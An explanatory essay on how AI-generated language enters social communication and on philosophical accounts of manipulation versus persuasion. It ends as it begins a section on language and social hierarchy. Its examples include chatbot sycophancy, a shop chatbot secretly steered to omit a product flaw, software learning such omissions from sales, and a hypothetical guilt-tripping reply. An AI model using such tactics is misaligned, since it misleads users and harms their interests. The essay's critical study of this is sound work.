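# Persuasion and Manipulation by AI-Generated Language in Social Communication

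## How AI-generated language enters people's conversations

AI-generated language is text or speech that a computer program composes in reply to some input. Such programs have existed since the 1960s, when the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum built ELIZA, a simple conversation program that some users took for a person. Its successors, up to voice assistants such as Siri and Alexa, could do little beyond narrow tasks. In November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot, or program that people converse with in ordinary language. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) put ChatGPT's weekly users at 1.2 billion.

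People now ask chatbots for advice, let them draft messages to friends and employers, and read online posts written by programs, often without knowing it. All of this language can influence people, meaning that it can affect their beliefs, feelings or actions. Some of this influence is ordinary persuasion, which works through openly offered reasons that the listener can inspect and reject. Manipulation is, roughly, influence that works in some other way, stops short of coercion and wrongs the person influenced, though philosophers dispute the exact definition. Chatbot language rarely sounds persuasive or manipulative, and for technical reasons it mostly sounds neutral or helpful.

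### Where the tone comes from

A modern chatbot uses a large language model, a program that computes a probability for every word or word fragment that could come next in a text. The model picks one of the likelier candidates, adds it to the text, and repeats this until the reply is complete. Engineers train the model on an enormous body of writing. At each point in that writing, the training procedure compares the model's prediction with the word that follows, then adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly to make that word more probable. After a vast number of these adjustments, the model can continue almost any text plausibly.

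At this stage, a model may respond to a question with an answer, more questions, or the sort of insult found in some online forums, because all of these follow questions in its training text. Companies therefore train it further on sample conversations that contain good replies. Then they show people two or more replies to the same request and ask which is better. They use many such choices to build a second program that predicts which reply a rater would prefer, and they adjust the language model until its replies score well on that prediction. This technique is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Many companies now have AI systems do part of the rating, following written rules.

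Raters tend to prefer replies that are clear, courteous and complete, and company guidelines usually tell them to mark down insults and one-sided answers on contested politics. Models tuned on these ratings therefore write in a recognisable style. When a user asks whether to leave a job, for example, the reply includes an acknowledgement that the decision is hard, considerations on both sides and an offer of more help. Wu, Ng and colleagues (2026), in *AI writing on social media is associated with greater engagement and productivity*, conjecture that the same tuning might make models very good at writing appealing posts. It can also cause sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

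A reply can sound balanced and still favor one side. The reply about the job, for example, could keep an even-handed tone while listing four reasons to stay and two to leave, and putting security ahead of satisfaction. A rater who compares a few replies to a single request is unlikely to notice a bias that shows up only across thousands of requests.

Tuning sets a model's default manner, and whoever deploys the model can then change it. The business or person who runs a chatbot, its operator, can place instructions before every conversation that the user does not see. Using these instructions to give the chatbot a goal or a stance is called steering. A shop might instruct its assistant to recommend the house brand. Steering can also serve a more public-spirited purpose. In *Taming toxic talk*, Foote, Kumar and colleagues (2026) steered chatbots to talk with Reddit users who had recently posted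 insults or threats. They wrote separate instructions that told the chatbots to tell stories, appeal to the norms of the group or encourage self-reflection. The most common failure in trial runs was that the chatbots behaved too much alike, and the researchers had to strengthen the instructions, which suggests that the default manner is fairly hard to change. The study also shows that a few paragraphs of plain English are enough to change how the same model tries to influence people.

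### Partner, co-writer and account

AI-generated language enters social communication in three ways: people talk directly to an AI, people write messages to each other with hidden help from an AI, and accounts post AI-generated text among people's posts. These differ in what the recipient knows about the AI's involvement.

Scott Criqui, a human resources executive in the Kansas City area, describes AI in a Newsday report as a "thought partner" for problems at work and career decisions. He created a "personal coach" by uploading a statement of his values and the results of personality assessments, and he checks big decisions with it. He also wonders whether he relies on AI when he could be talking to friends and co-workers. Although Criqui knows that the words come from a machine, he can't tell from one conversation whether another user with the same problem would have received different advice.

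*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 5,119 people in February 2026, found that about half of US adults use chatbots. Pew Research Center's *About a quarter of U.S. adults use chatbots daily* (2026) gives the exact figures: 24% use one every day, including 4% who do so almost constantly, and 51% do not use them at all. Most of this use is mundane, such as searching for information, which around four in ten adults do with a chatbot. One in ten use chatbots for emotional support, and fewer use them for companionship. In YouGov's *AI Usage* (2026), a poll of 1,082 people in the US, 25% had asked AI for advice on a personal matter, and 50% ruled it out.

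American surveys, however, describe a minority of users. More than half of ChatGPT's active users write mainly in a language other than English, according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026). *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026) examined conversations in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan and classed between 55% and 64% of them as personal rather than work or coursework. Health and wellness was a leading personal topic in all four countries.

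AI can write part of a conversation without the recipient knowing. For example, a woman opens a message from an old colleague in Gmail and finds a finished reply below it. The reply has her usual greeting and sign-off because the program has analysed her past emails to imitate her style. She sends it, and the colleague reads a warm note from a friend with no sign that a program chose the words. Researchers call this AI-mediated communication. Following Hancock and colleagues, *Standard-Anchored Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI* (2026) defines it as communication between people in which an intelligent agent modifies, augments or generates messages on a communicator's behalf. One of the paper's examples is teachers' messages to parents, where the teacher remains accountable for every line, even if AI drafted it.

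Email programs have offered short canned replies for about a decade. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation* (2025) describes how language models extended these to longer messages that fit the exchange. It is harder to establish how many people accept them. Gmail has 3 billion users, according to Google's *Gmail is entering the Gemini era*, but that figure shows how many people the tools could reach, not how many accept their suggestions. Fortune reported in January 2026 that, according to Google's internal data, 70% of business customers who tried the drafting tool "Help Me Write" accepted its suggestion.

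Polls disagree on how many people use AI to write to others, mainly because they ask different people different questions. YouGov found that 20% had used AI to write an email to someone and that 52% would not consider it. Verasight's *At home, people mostly use AI for writing and recommendations* (2025) reports that 45% use it to write or edit personal messages, emails or posts, but it combines these uses in one figure and seems to have asked only people who already use AI. In a separate YouGov poll, most Americans said they had never used the AI features in their messaging apps, and those who had mostly used them to write, rewrite or edit texts.

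Institutions began using language models for writing early. *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) estimated that by late 2024, models had helped write about 18% of the text in consumer complaints about financial services and up to 24% of the text in corporate press releases.

Some users ask a chatbot to help plan a conversation, then write the message themselves. *From Content to Strategy* (2026) calls this AI-guided communication. For example, the chatbot might suggest what to raise with an angry sister and how to approach it, while the user chooses the words. The chatbot's role here falls between partner and co-writer. Software that looks for machine-written sentences can't measure this use because the user wrote the message.

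AI-generated language is disclosed least when an automated account posts among people. For example, someone announces a new job on LinkedIn, and a minute later a friendly comment appears under a stranger's name and photograph. A program wrote and posted the comment without anyone reading the announcement. Fortune (2026) reported in July that LinkedIn blocks hundreds of thousands of automated comment attempts every day, but the number that get through is unknown.

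Researchers can estimate how much of the text on a platform came from a model. Between April and June 2026, Pangram, a company that makes AI detectors, collected results from volunteers whose browser extension scanned more than a million posts as they scrolled. The Decoder's *LinkedIn is the undisputed king of long-form AI slop* reports that, among posts of more than 250 words, the detector classed 41% on LinkedIn as fully AI-generated, 29% on X, 13% on Reddit and 10% on Substack. Most of the conversation on Reddit happens in replies, and the detector classed 98% of those as human.

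Pangram estimates its detector's false-positive rate at about one in 10,000. Its chief executive told 404 Media, for *LinkedIn and X Are Flooded With AI Spam, Browsing Data Suggests*, that the true share of AI text is probably higher than measured, because people who install a detector are likely to avoid such posts. That is plausible, but these volunteers may also differ from other users in ways that raise the measured share. The larger problem is that a detector classifies text and cannot tell whether a person or an automated account posted it. It would flag both a named manager's post written by a chatbot and a post from an automated account with a stolen photograph. Pangram interprets the LinkedIn figures as a sign that people willingly let AI speak for them under their real names at work. If so, much of that 41% comes from AI acting as a hidden co-writer.

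Comparisons over time are rough because the detectors and samples differ. *Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) cites an estimate that about 2.5% of Reddit posts between January 2022 and July 2024 were AI-generated, and PPC Land gives a figure of 11.6% for top-level Reddit posts in Pangram's data. A rise is believable, but these figures are not a reliable measure of its size.

An essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute before the 2024 US election argued that generative AI makes disinformation cheaper to produce but no cheaper to get into people's feeds, which was always the hard part. This argument is still persuasive for automated accounts, as LinkedIn's blocking suggests. It is much less persuasive for chatbots and messages co-written with AI, because people who open a chatbot are already giving it their attention, and a co-written email comes from someone the reader knows.

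### How researchers measure influence

An invented experiment can illustrate most of what readers need to understand the real ones. Researchers want to know whether a chatbot can raise support for banning cars from a city centre. They ask 200 people to rate their support from 0 to 100, and the average is 50. They then toss a coin for each person to decide whether that person talks to a chatbot that argues for the ban or talks to the same chatbot about cooking. Suppose each group ends up with 100 people. The cooking group is the control group. Afterwards everyone rates the ban again, and the average is 58 among those who heard the arguments and 52 in the control group.

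The views of people who heard the arguments changed by 8 points between the before and after measurements. The control group's views changed by 2 points without any arguments, perhaps because a news story broke that day or because people reconsider a question when they are asked it twice. The effect of the arguments is the difference, 6 points. Random assignment justifies the subtraction because it means the two groups should differ in age, politics or stubbornness only by chance.

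Researchers report a change like this as 6 percentage points. They use the same unit for shares. If 40% of the control group and 46% of the others sign a petition for the ban, the effect is 6 percentage points, although the number of signatures has risen by 15%. Headline writers often confuse percentage points with percent changes.

To compare studies that use different scales, researchers divide the effect by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's answers vary. If the standard deviation for ratings of the car ban is 24, meaning that most ratings lie within about 24 points of the average, a 6-point effect is 6 ÷ 24 = 0.25 standard deviations. On a question where people agree more closely, with a standard deviation of 12, the same 6-point effect would be 0.5 standard deviations.

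The result also has a margin of error due to chance. If individual changes in the example have a standard deviation of 15 points, groups of 100 give a margin of about 4 points either way, so the true effect plausibly lies between 2 and 10 points. An average change of 6 points could also mean that everyone moved by 6 points, or that one person in ten moved by 60 and the rest didn't move.

Causes are much harder to establish without random assignment. Wu and colleagues scored 995,629 LinkedIn posts from 0 to 1 for signs of AI writing and compared posts by the same person. A score 0.1 higher was associated with 1.5% more reactions and comments. But users chose which posts to write with AI, and they may have chosen the ones they cared about most. Higher-scoring posts also tended to be longer, and length alone accounted for about 60% of the association.

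What a study measures matters as much as its design. Most experiments record what people say they believe minutes after the conversation. Foote and colleagues instead counted participants' toxic comments over the following month. They randomly assigned people to have a conversation or to join a control group that agreed to take part but had none. About a fifth of the participants reflected on their behaviour while chatting, but the researchers found no significant change in what participants went on to post.

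### Two questions

The 6-point effect in the car ban example would look the same if the chatbot had explained the evidence on air quality, invented a statistic or played on a participant's loneliness. A measured effect shows that influence occurred, but whether it was manipulation depends on how the chatbot produced it.

An average also doesn't show who gains. A social hierarchy is a lasting ranking, by status, power or access, of groups defined by traits such as class, gender, race or language variety. Language is part of the ranking because schools and employers treat one form of it, the standard variety, as correct, and people who grew up speaking another form can be judged unfavorably for it in a job interview. If an AI co-writer turned every job application into the standard variety, applicants who speak another variety might get more interviews, but employers might also grow less tolerant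 of other ways of writing because they would rarely see them. To find out which happens, researchers have to compare groups, either by following real people or through an audit, a test that feeds a model matched inputs and compares its outputs without human readers.

AI-generated language that mostly sounds neutral or helpful raises two questions that have to be answered separately: whether it manipulates the people who read it, and whether it strengthens existing social hierarchies among them.

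## What separates manipulation from ordinary persuasion

Suppose Irving wants Tonya to do something and his arguments have failed. He could charm her, make her feel guilty, exaggerate the benefits, nag her for a week, or make her doubt her own judgement until she relies on his. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) opens with ten such tactics. People call all of them manipulation, yet they have little in common on the surface. For example, exaggeration works best if Tonya doesn't notice it, but she has to notice nagging for it to work.

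Philosophers have proposed several definitions of manipulation. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, points out that designers who start from different definitions will probably build different systems. For example, a company that defines manipulation as hidden influence will disclose what its chatbot is for, while one that defines it as pressure will look for guilt trips in the chatbot's messages and may disclose nothing.

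Researchers also disagree about how manipulation relates to persuasion. Many philosophers contrast the two, while some AI researchers class manipulation as a kind of persuasion. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) uses "persuasion" for any influence on beliefs or actions that a person could in theory resist. It divides persuasion into rational persuasion, which works through relevant facts and sound reasons, and manipulation, which exploits biases and mental shortcuts or misrepresents information in ways likely to impair someone's decision-making. Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) bases its experiments on this division. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) treats persuasion and manipulation as overlapping, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026)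 notes that experts often contrast manipulation specifically with "rational persuasion".

The disagreement is mostly about terminology, since rational persuasion in this scheme is close to ordinary persuasion. It matters when someone claims that a new model is "more persuasive", because as El-Sayed and colleagues use the word, a model can become more persuasive by making better arguments or by lying more effectively.

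### A recommendation from a shop

An invented case helps to compare the definitions. A woman asks a shop's chatbot for a vacuum cleaner for a small flat. The shop has given the chatbot hidden instructions to recommend the house brand, stay friendly, say nothing false and raise no drawbacks unless the customer asks. The chatbot sympathises about the lack of storage space and truthfully tells her that the house model weighs two kilos, fits behind a door, costs $180 and has a two-year guarantee. It doesn't mention that the battery usually fails in the third year and costs $80 to replace, or that the shop sells a $200 rival without this problem. She buys the house model.

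The shop could reply that no recommendation can include everything, so selecting facts can't be manipulative. Defenders of nudges, which are small design choices that steer people without removing any options, argue similarly. Something has to go at eye level in a cafeteria, they say, so putting fruit there manipulates nobody. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counters that passengers in a crowded subway car can't help bumping into each other, but this doesn't entitle Jones to bump a rival for a job out of the door just before it closes. Similarly, a chatbot has to select facts, but it doesn't follow that a shop may have it select them purely to sell. The analogy shows that deliberate selection can be wrong, but we need a definition to settle when it amounts to manipulation.

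### Hidden influence

In *Online Manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2018) define manipulation as hidden influence, which subverts another person's power to decide. They count an influence as hidden if the target isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it. Their later article *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* adds that online manipulators target and exploit weaknesses in how people make decisions.

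The definition works best for influences such as framing. Some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose an operation if they hear that 90% of patients survive it than if they hear that 10% die. A surgeon who exploits this relies on patients not noticing how the wording affects them. Secrecy also seems to separate manipulation from both argument and coercion, since an arguer needs the listener to see the argument and a robber needs the victim to see the gun.

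Much manipulation is done openly, however. A teenager who nags for a new phone hides neither the method nor the aim. Klenk repeats an example from the philosopher Anne Barnhill, in which an estate agent fills a house with the smell of fresh cookies before a viewing. The buyers may know exactly what the agent is doing and still like the house more because of it. Jongepier and Klenk (2022), in *Online manipulation*, note that a defender of the view that manipulation must be hidden could reclassify guilt trips and similar tactics as coercion, but that seems implausible for the teenager's nagging.

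Whether the shop's chatbot manipulates the customer depends on what has to be hidden. She can see that it is recommending the shop's product, but she can't see the instruction or the missing facts about the battery, so on most readings it manipulates her. If hiding the fact that a machine wrote the words were enough, all undisclosed AI writing would count as manipulation, including a thank-you note.

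Suppose the shop puts a plain notice above the chat saying that the assistant promotes the shop's own brand and mentions only its strengths. If manipulation is defined as hidden influence, the chatbot is no longer manipulating customers, although its sentences haven't changed. Klenk objects that this definition shifts the burden onto victims, who have to learn to spot tricks, when regulators could deal with the people who use them. The objection concerns the effects of adopting the definition rather than its accuracy, but it still has some force for chatbots, because a shop could post the notice and change nothing else.

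### Bypassing or undermining reason

Other definitions concern what manipulation does to reasoning. Literally "bypassing" reason means changing what people do without engaging their reasoning at all, as subliminal advertisements would if they were as effective as people imagine. None of Irving's tactics would qualify, because Tonya still deliberates whichever one he uses.

The philosopher Joseph Raz offered a looser definition, that manipulation "perverts the way that person reaches decisions, forms preferences, or adopts goals". *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?* (Gorin, 2014) describes a case that fits. Officials use a compliant press to frighten the public, then introduce a bill that increases their own power and present it as a security measure. Frightened citizens give safety too much weight and don't examine the rest of the bill. But if any non-rational influence perverts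 reasoning, then so do graphic warnings about smoking and smart clothes at a job interview, and few people would call those manipulative.

Gorin's main argument is that a manipulator need not bypass or subvert someone's reasoning. In one of his cases, a person plans to tell you an enormous lie in two months and spends the time earning your trust with sensible advice, sound arguments and facts you can easily check. The person then has to leave the country and never tells the lie. You reasoned well throughout and had good grounds for your trust, but if you later found the plan in a diary, you could still reasonably conclude that this person had been manipulating you. In another case, a politician cares only about global warming but campaigns on whatever policies are popular and argues for them well. After winning, she pursues climate policies that most of her voters oppose. In Gorin's view,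 manipulators care whether a reason works, not whether it is good, so they will use good reasons when those work best.

Both manipulators conceal a plan, so a defender of the hidden-influence definition could cite these cases as support. Someone could also insist that the two months of honest advice only prepare for manipulation. Even so, the cases make it hard to argue, as the shop would, that influence through true statements and sound arguments is always ordinary persuasion.

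Massimo Renzo's definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes from a 2025 paper, takes account of this. For Renzo, manipulators intentionally interfere with people's efforts to respond to their reasons, so that those people either fail to do what they have reason to do or do it for the wrong reason. The manipulator uses the target's reasoning rather than bypassing it. The shop fits this definition fairly well, because it gives the customer only facts that favour the house brand and then relies on her to weigh size, price and guarantee with some care.

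A difficulty for Renzo is that "reasons" can mean several things. The customer had good reason to buy the $180 model given what she knew, but she probably had more reason to buy the rival given all the facts. We can't say whether the shop made her fall short of her reasons until we know which reasons count.

### Trickery and pressure

Robert Noggle proposed in 1996 that manipulation is an attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of certain ideals. Beliefs should be true, emotions should fit the situation, and attention should go to what matters most for the choice. Claudia Mills defines manipulation more narrowly, as knowingly offering "bad reasons, disguised as good". Barnhill adds that the result is typically not in the target's self-interest. The standard example is Shakespeare's Iago, who gives Othello false beliefs, groundless suspicions and murderous jealousy.

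Noggle's definition is useful for text that is accurate but selective because it includes an ideal of attention. A chatbot can direct a customer's attention to a vacuum cleaner's weight and away from its battery while saying only true things. For Noggle, whether this is trickery depends on the ideals of the person doing it. A shop manager who knows that the battery matters and hopes customers won't think about it is tricking them, but one who sincerely believes that nobody keeps a cheap vacuum cleaner for three years is not, even if their chatbots give identical replies. Other philosophers apply an objective standard, by which both managers might be tricking their customers.

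Defining manipulation as trickery leaves out manipulation by pressure. Klenk's *Interpersonal Manipulation* gives the example of Mark, a terrible cook, who tells his wife Carola to eat the lunch he made or he will hurt himself. He isn't trying to give her a false belief or a misplaced emotion, and his threat gives her a real reason to eat.

In 1986, Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King based their account of manipulation on pressure. In their example, a patient isn't convinced that a drug is the best course but takes it to avoid upsetting the physician. Refusing would be awkward for the patient but not overwhelmingly difficult. They class cases like this, which fall between rational persuasion and coercion, as manipulation. Their account fits nagging, peer pressure and emotional blackmail well, but it leaves out Iago's lies and other pure misdirection. Most philosophers who write about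 pressure accept this limit and regard pressure as one kind of manipulation among others.

The shop's chatbot doesn't pressure the customer, who can close the window at any time. It would start to pressure her if, when she hesitated, it told her how hard it had worked on her request and how sad it would be to see her go.

### Definitions that contain an "or"

Trickery and pressure both look like manipulation, so some definitions accept either. In 1978, Joel Rudinow defined manipulation as influence by deception or by playing on a supposed weakness. Philosophers call such definitions disjunctive. They appeal to AI researchers, who need a definition they can apply to thousands of conversations. Kenton and colleagues (2021), whose work Klenk discusses, counted bypassing reason, trickery and pressure as manipulation because they thought a wider definition would make systems safer. *CogManip*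 (2026), a test of manipulative behaviour in language models, covers 15 strategies, grouped into distorted information, exploited emotions and hidden strategic aims.

Defining manipulation as "trickery or pressure" doesn't explain what the two have in common, or why we should object to both. Any mistake in how we define either one also becomes a mistake in the definition of manipulation. The two also need different remedies, since a disclosure notice might deal with a hidden aim but would do nothing about a guilt trip.

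Klenk also notes that wording alone seldom reveals manipulation, which makes it hard to detect by searching text. "You promised to give it to me!" could belong to a guilt trip or to a fair complaint. The shop's reply is even harder to judge because it contains no suspicious wording. A rater checking it against a list of strategies could fault it only for leaving out information about the battery, and only if the rater already knew about the battery.

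Noggle has since tried to identify what trickery and pressure have in common. In his 2025 account, all manipulation induces mistakes. Trickery leads people into faulty beliefs or emotions, and pressure leads them to act against their better judgement. Carola's case is hard to fit into this account, because eating a bad lunch to stop her husband from hurting himself may not be a mistake.

Other philosophers doubt any definition will succeed. Felicia Ackerman and Shlomo Cohen think cases of manipulation resemble each other without sharing any one feature. Barnhill takes a more practical approach and suggests identifying the feature that made people complain, then asking whether influence with that feature is a problem. In the shop, the chatbot leaves out an important fact to serve a goal the customer can't see. A regulator could probably write a rule about that without settling what manipulation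 is.

### When nobody intends it

Nearly all of these definitions refer to what the manipulator intends. This seems natural when the manipulator is a person. Marcia Baron points out how odd it would be to apologise for manipulating someone and add that you hadn't meant to. The shop's instruction poses no problem for these definitions, because a person wrote it and the chatbot is that person's tool, much like a brochure.

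But suppose the shop gives no instruction about brands. Its software tries thousands of versions of each reply and keeps the most profitable ones. After a month, the chatbot praises the house model's weight and guarantee and never mentions the battery. Its replies match the steered chatbot's word for word, but nobody decided to leave anything out. Website owners already use similar software. Klenk describes automated tests that compare versions of a page on live visitors and install the winner, which may include a deceptive design the owner never asked for.

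Jongepier and Klenk distinguish two requirements for manipulation that such software might fail. The first is that a manipulator must be capable of having intentions at all, and the second is that it must have a particular intention, such as to mislead. Baron relaxes the second requirement. She thinks it is enough to aim at getting your way and be reckless about how you do it. Kate Manne goes further. In her example, Joan gives extravagant gifts to relatives who neglect her. The gifts are a manipulative attempt to make the relatives feel guilty, although Joan has no conscious intention of doing so. These arguments help explain manipulation by people who don't understand their own motives, but they don't obviously apply to a program that may have no motives.

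The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out several ways to respond. We could drop the requirement that manipulation be intentional, or keep it and conclude that software doesn't manipulate anyone. We could also say that technology manipulates only in a looser sense, or blame designers for taking too little care. The last response suits a shop that chose to optimise for profit and never looked at the results. It becomes less convincing as systems do things that a careful designer couldn't have foreseen.

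Klenk defines an influence as manipulative if it is directed at some goal and the influencer didn't choose the method in order to reveal reasons to the target. Klenk calls this the indifference view and compares it to the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's analysis of bullshit, in which bullshit differs from lying because the bullshitter doesn't care what the truth is.

The goal doesn't have to be anyone's intention. Klenk (2024), in *Rethinking Manipulation*, argues that a cancellation page that wears people out has the function of keeping subscribers, whatever its designers intended. Similarly, a video site's "watch next" feature selects whatever is likely to hold people's attention, regardless of whether they have any reason to watch it. The shop's software keeps sentences because they sell, so it too manipulates customers, even if nobody involved intended to.

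Klenk's earlier paper, *Interpersonal Manipulation*, turned this into a test of what the influencer would have done if the chosen method had not revealed reasons. A persuader would have switched to another method, while a manipulator might have kept the same one. Klenk saw a problem with people who can be influenced only by good reasons. If written proofs are the only way to influence Mr Spock, even a schemer passes the test, because every available method reveals reasons. Klenk therefore added a condition that the chosen method would in fact reveal reasons, but a schemer's proofs appear to satisfy that too. The later wording handles the case better, since the schemer chooses proofs because they work on Spock and not in order to reveal reasons.

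We can't directly observe what explains a choice. Klenk suggests estimating what a system would have written if it had aimed to reveal reasons to this particular user, and treating a large gap between that and the real reply as a sign of indifference. With the steered chatbot, a researcher could approximate this by deleting the shop's instruction, asking the same question and checking whether the reply now mentions the battery. The comparison is imperfect because the model may be biased even without the instruction. This test can't be used on the software that learned from sales, because it has no instruction to delete.

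The most serious objection to the indifference view is that it may count too much as manipulation. Klenk concedes that generative AI might turn out to be manipulative by definition, which would erase the distinction between legitimate and illegitimate uses. In a 2024 paper, Klenk described systems like ChatGPT as not yet pursuing goals beyond predicting text, and treated optimisation for influence as a future development. However, tuning on human ratings already favours replies that raters are likely to prefer. Revealing reasons may be part of the explanation for those replies if raters prefer good explanations, but not if they prefer flattery. Most chatbots are probably tuned on a mixture of both preferences, and the definition gives no threshold for when that mixture makes a chatbot manipulative.

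In one of Klenk's own examples, a marketer puts up a poster that describes the actual benefits of a new medicine. Klenk says the marketer can avoid manipulating passers-by without caring about the goals of each one. But the shop's chatbot also describes actual benefits, and marketers usually choose which benefits to mention because they expect them to sell. So either the poster is manipulative after all, or revealing reasons only has to be part of why someone chooses what to say. In the second case, the shop can defend its chatbot too, since low weight and a guarantee are real reasons to buy a vacuum cleaner.

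The indifference view is still the most promising of these accounts for machines, because we can apply it without settling whether a language model has intentions. In its present form, it seems better suited to comparing how indifferent two systems are to reasons than to classifying individual replies as manipulative or not.

### Where the verdicts differ

The table applies each definition to three versions of the shop case. The customer reads the same words in all three, and in the first two the manager knows that the battery matters. The philosophers who gave these definitions haven't judged this case themselves, and some might dispute the answers.

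| Is it manipulation? | Hidden instruction | Instruction disclosed in a plain notice | No instruction; software learned from sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum) | Yes | No | Yes, unless someone must intend it |
| Bypassing reason, taken literally | No | No | No |
| Undermining reason (Renzo) | Yes | Probably not | No |
| Trickery (Noggle) | Yes | Probably not | No |
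| Pressure (Faden, Beauchamp and King) | No | No | No |
| Bypassing, trickery or pressure (Kenton and colleagues) | Yes, as trickery | Probably not | No |
| Indifference (Klenk) | Yes | Yes, unless the medicine poster's exemption applies | Yes |

Under most of the definitions, the hidden instruction is manipulation, even though every sentence is true and friendly. The definitions differ more on the other two versions, and those differences affect policy. If manipulation is hidden influence, an honest notice solves the problem. If it is indifference, a notice may not be enough. If it requires an intention to trick, a company could avoid the charge by letting software discover the tricks.

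### A flood of accurate facts

Suppose a chatbot argues for banning cars from a city centre and gives 40 accurate statistics in ten minutes. If each takes three minutes to check, checking them all would take two hours. This isn't obviously ordinary persuasion, because the listener can reject the statistics but has no realistic chance to check them.

El-Sayed and colleagues hold that an argument in a language or technical vocabulary the listener can't understand isn't rational persuasion and veers towards manipulation disguised as rational persuasion. The car-ban statistics are different because the listener can understand each one, though there are too many to manage together.

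An argument isn't manipulative just because the listener can't check it. A patient can't verify most of what a doctor says during an appointment, and Klenk notes that people often accept testimony at face value without anyone manipulating them. But listeners who can't check an argument have to trust the speaker to choose facts fairly as well as state them accurately. Patients have some grounds for this trust, such as the doctor's training and legal duties. Someone who talks to a steered chatbot may not know who steered it or why. If the chatbot gives 40 true facts in favour of the ban and omits the strongest one against it, the listener gets a false picture of the evidence, just as the shop's customer did.

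The number of facts could also persuade by itself. A listener might think that a side with 40 statistics must be right, which is often a poor mental shortcut. A designer who adds facts to trigger this response is offering a bad reason disguised as a good one, in Mills's sense. If a system has merely learned that long lists change minds, the result is clearly manipulation only under the indifference view. Researchers could test for the effect by adding true but irrelevant facts to a strong argument and measuring whether the longer version changes more minds.

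Presenting a large number of facts can be ordinary persuasion if the listener can take time to examine them, for example by asking which three matter most, asking for the best evidence on the other side, and deciding another day. Chatbots suit this quite well because people can question them for as long as they like. Without that opportunity, even an honest presentation of so many facts is closer to testimony than to argument, and it becomes manipulative if the system selects facts to mislead or relies on their number to overwhelm the listener.

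### Process harm and outcome harm

People object to manipulation partly because it subverts their reasoning and partly because it can leave them or others worse off. El-Sayed and colleagues call the first process harm, which occurs whatever the result, and the second outcome harm. In their scheme, manipulation always involves process harm but does not always lead to outcome harm. Rational persuasion involves no process harm, but it can still cause outcome harm, as when sound arguments for a healthier diet lead someone to develop an eating disorder.

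The customer who bought the vacuum cleaner suffers outcome harm if she pays $180 and then $80 for a new battery, because she spends $60 more than the rival would have cost. If she instead moves abroad after two years and gives the machine away, she saves $20 and suffers no financial harm, even though the shop treated her the same way.

El-Sayed and colleagues concentrate on process harm because outcomes depend on circumstances that developers can't always foresee. Advice to count calories, for example, could help one user and endanger another who is already underweight. They sort AI persuasion methods into six groups and rank them by the risk of process harm. Deception and lack of transparency rank highest, together with overtly manipulative strategies such as fearmongering and gaslighting. Building rapport, seeming human and arranging the choices shown to people rank in the middle. Personalisation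 ranks lowest, because fitting a sound argument to the listener is part of arguing well.

The shop's chatbot is hard to place in this ranking. Politeness builds rapport, and cherry-picking facts arranges the customer's choices, so both belong in the middle. The hidden instruction might move the whole conversation to the top because it counts as a lack of transparency. El-Sayed and colleagues say that their ordering is "not an exact science" and that real conversations often mix rational persuasion with manipulation. Their example is a fitness coach who cites solid evidence about exercise and also shames a client's body.

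Philosophers disagree about what process harm consists of. A common answer is that manipulation reduces autonomy, roughly the ability to run your own life. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* calls this a deeper harm than any economic loss. Klenk and Hancock, in *Autonomy and online manipulation*, reply that someone can be manipulated and remain fully autonomous, and that only empirical tests could establish whether manipulative technology reduces autonomy. A case in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy supports their caution. Tonya has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and Irving manipulates her into keeping to her decision. He seems to support her autonomy, yet helping her honestly would still have been better.

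Another view is that manipulators treat people as devices to operate. Mills writes that they use reasons as "causal levers", and Renzo argues that they turn someone's own capacity to reason towards ends the manipulator has chosen. This view explains why Irving's manipulation is troubling even though he means well, and why the shop's is troubling even when its customer gets a bargain. It is less clear how the view applies to software that has no ends of its own, unless we attribute the ends to the company that profits from it.

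Few philosophers think manipulation is always wrong on balance. Most would allow an interrogator to manipulate a terrorist into revealing where a bomb is. Cohen denies that manipulation is even typically bad, because he counts as manipulation the small non-rational influences that put nervous people at ease and help conversations run smoothly. Under this broad definition, a chatbot's friendly manner could be manipulative but harmless.

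Process harm and outcome harm also require different evidence. If the shop surveyed its customers after three years and found them happy with their vacuum cleaners, that would be some evidence against outcome harm. To find out whether the chatbot had subverted their reasoning, researchers would need to know what it left out and why, and what the customers would have bought if it had told them about the battery.

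## How neutral-sounding language could reinforce social hierarchies

The idea that polite, ordinary language can keep one social group above another is much older than chatbots. Its best-known version comes from the French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu. Linguists have separately worked out how a sentence can convey a claim without stating it. Researchers have begun to apply both lines of work to language models.

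### Legitimate language

*Language and Symbolic Power* (Bourdieu, 1991) begins with the history of French. Until the eighteenth century, the dialects of northern France differed from one parish to the next. Villagers only needed their neighbours to understand them, so nobody had much reason to make one dialect the norm. Meanwhile, the speech of educated Parisians became the language of the state, and the other dialects lost standing. *Patois* had once meant speech that outsiders couldn't understand, but a dictionary of 1690 defined it as "corrupted and coarse speech". Later, schools taught the official language and government posts required school qualifications, so parents who spoke a dialect tried to speak French to their children.

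Bourdieu compares language to a market in which the standard variety, which he calls the legitimate language, earns its speakers good marks, jobs and respect. These rewards depend partly on scarcity, since a way of speaking that everyone learned at home would set nobody apart. People of all classes largely agree on which speech is best, although many can't speak that way. Bourdieu cites the linguist William Labov, who found that speakers from different classes judged pronunciations of "r" alike but pronounced it differently themselves.

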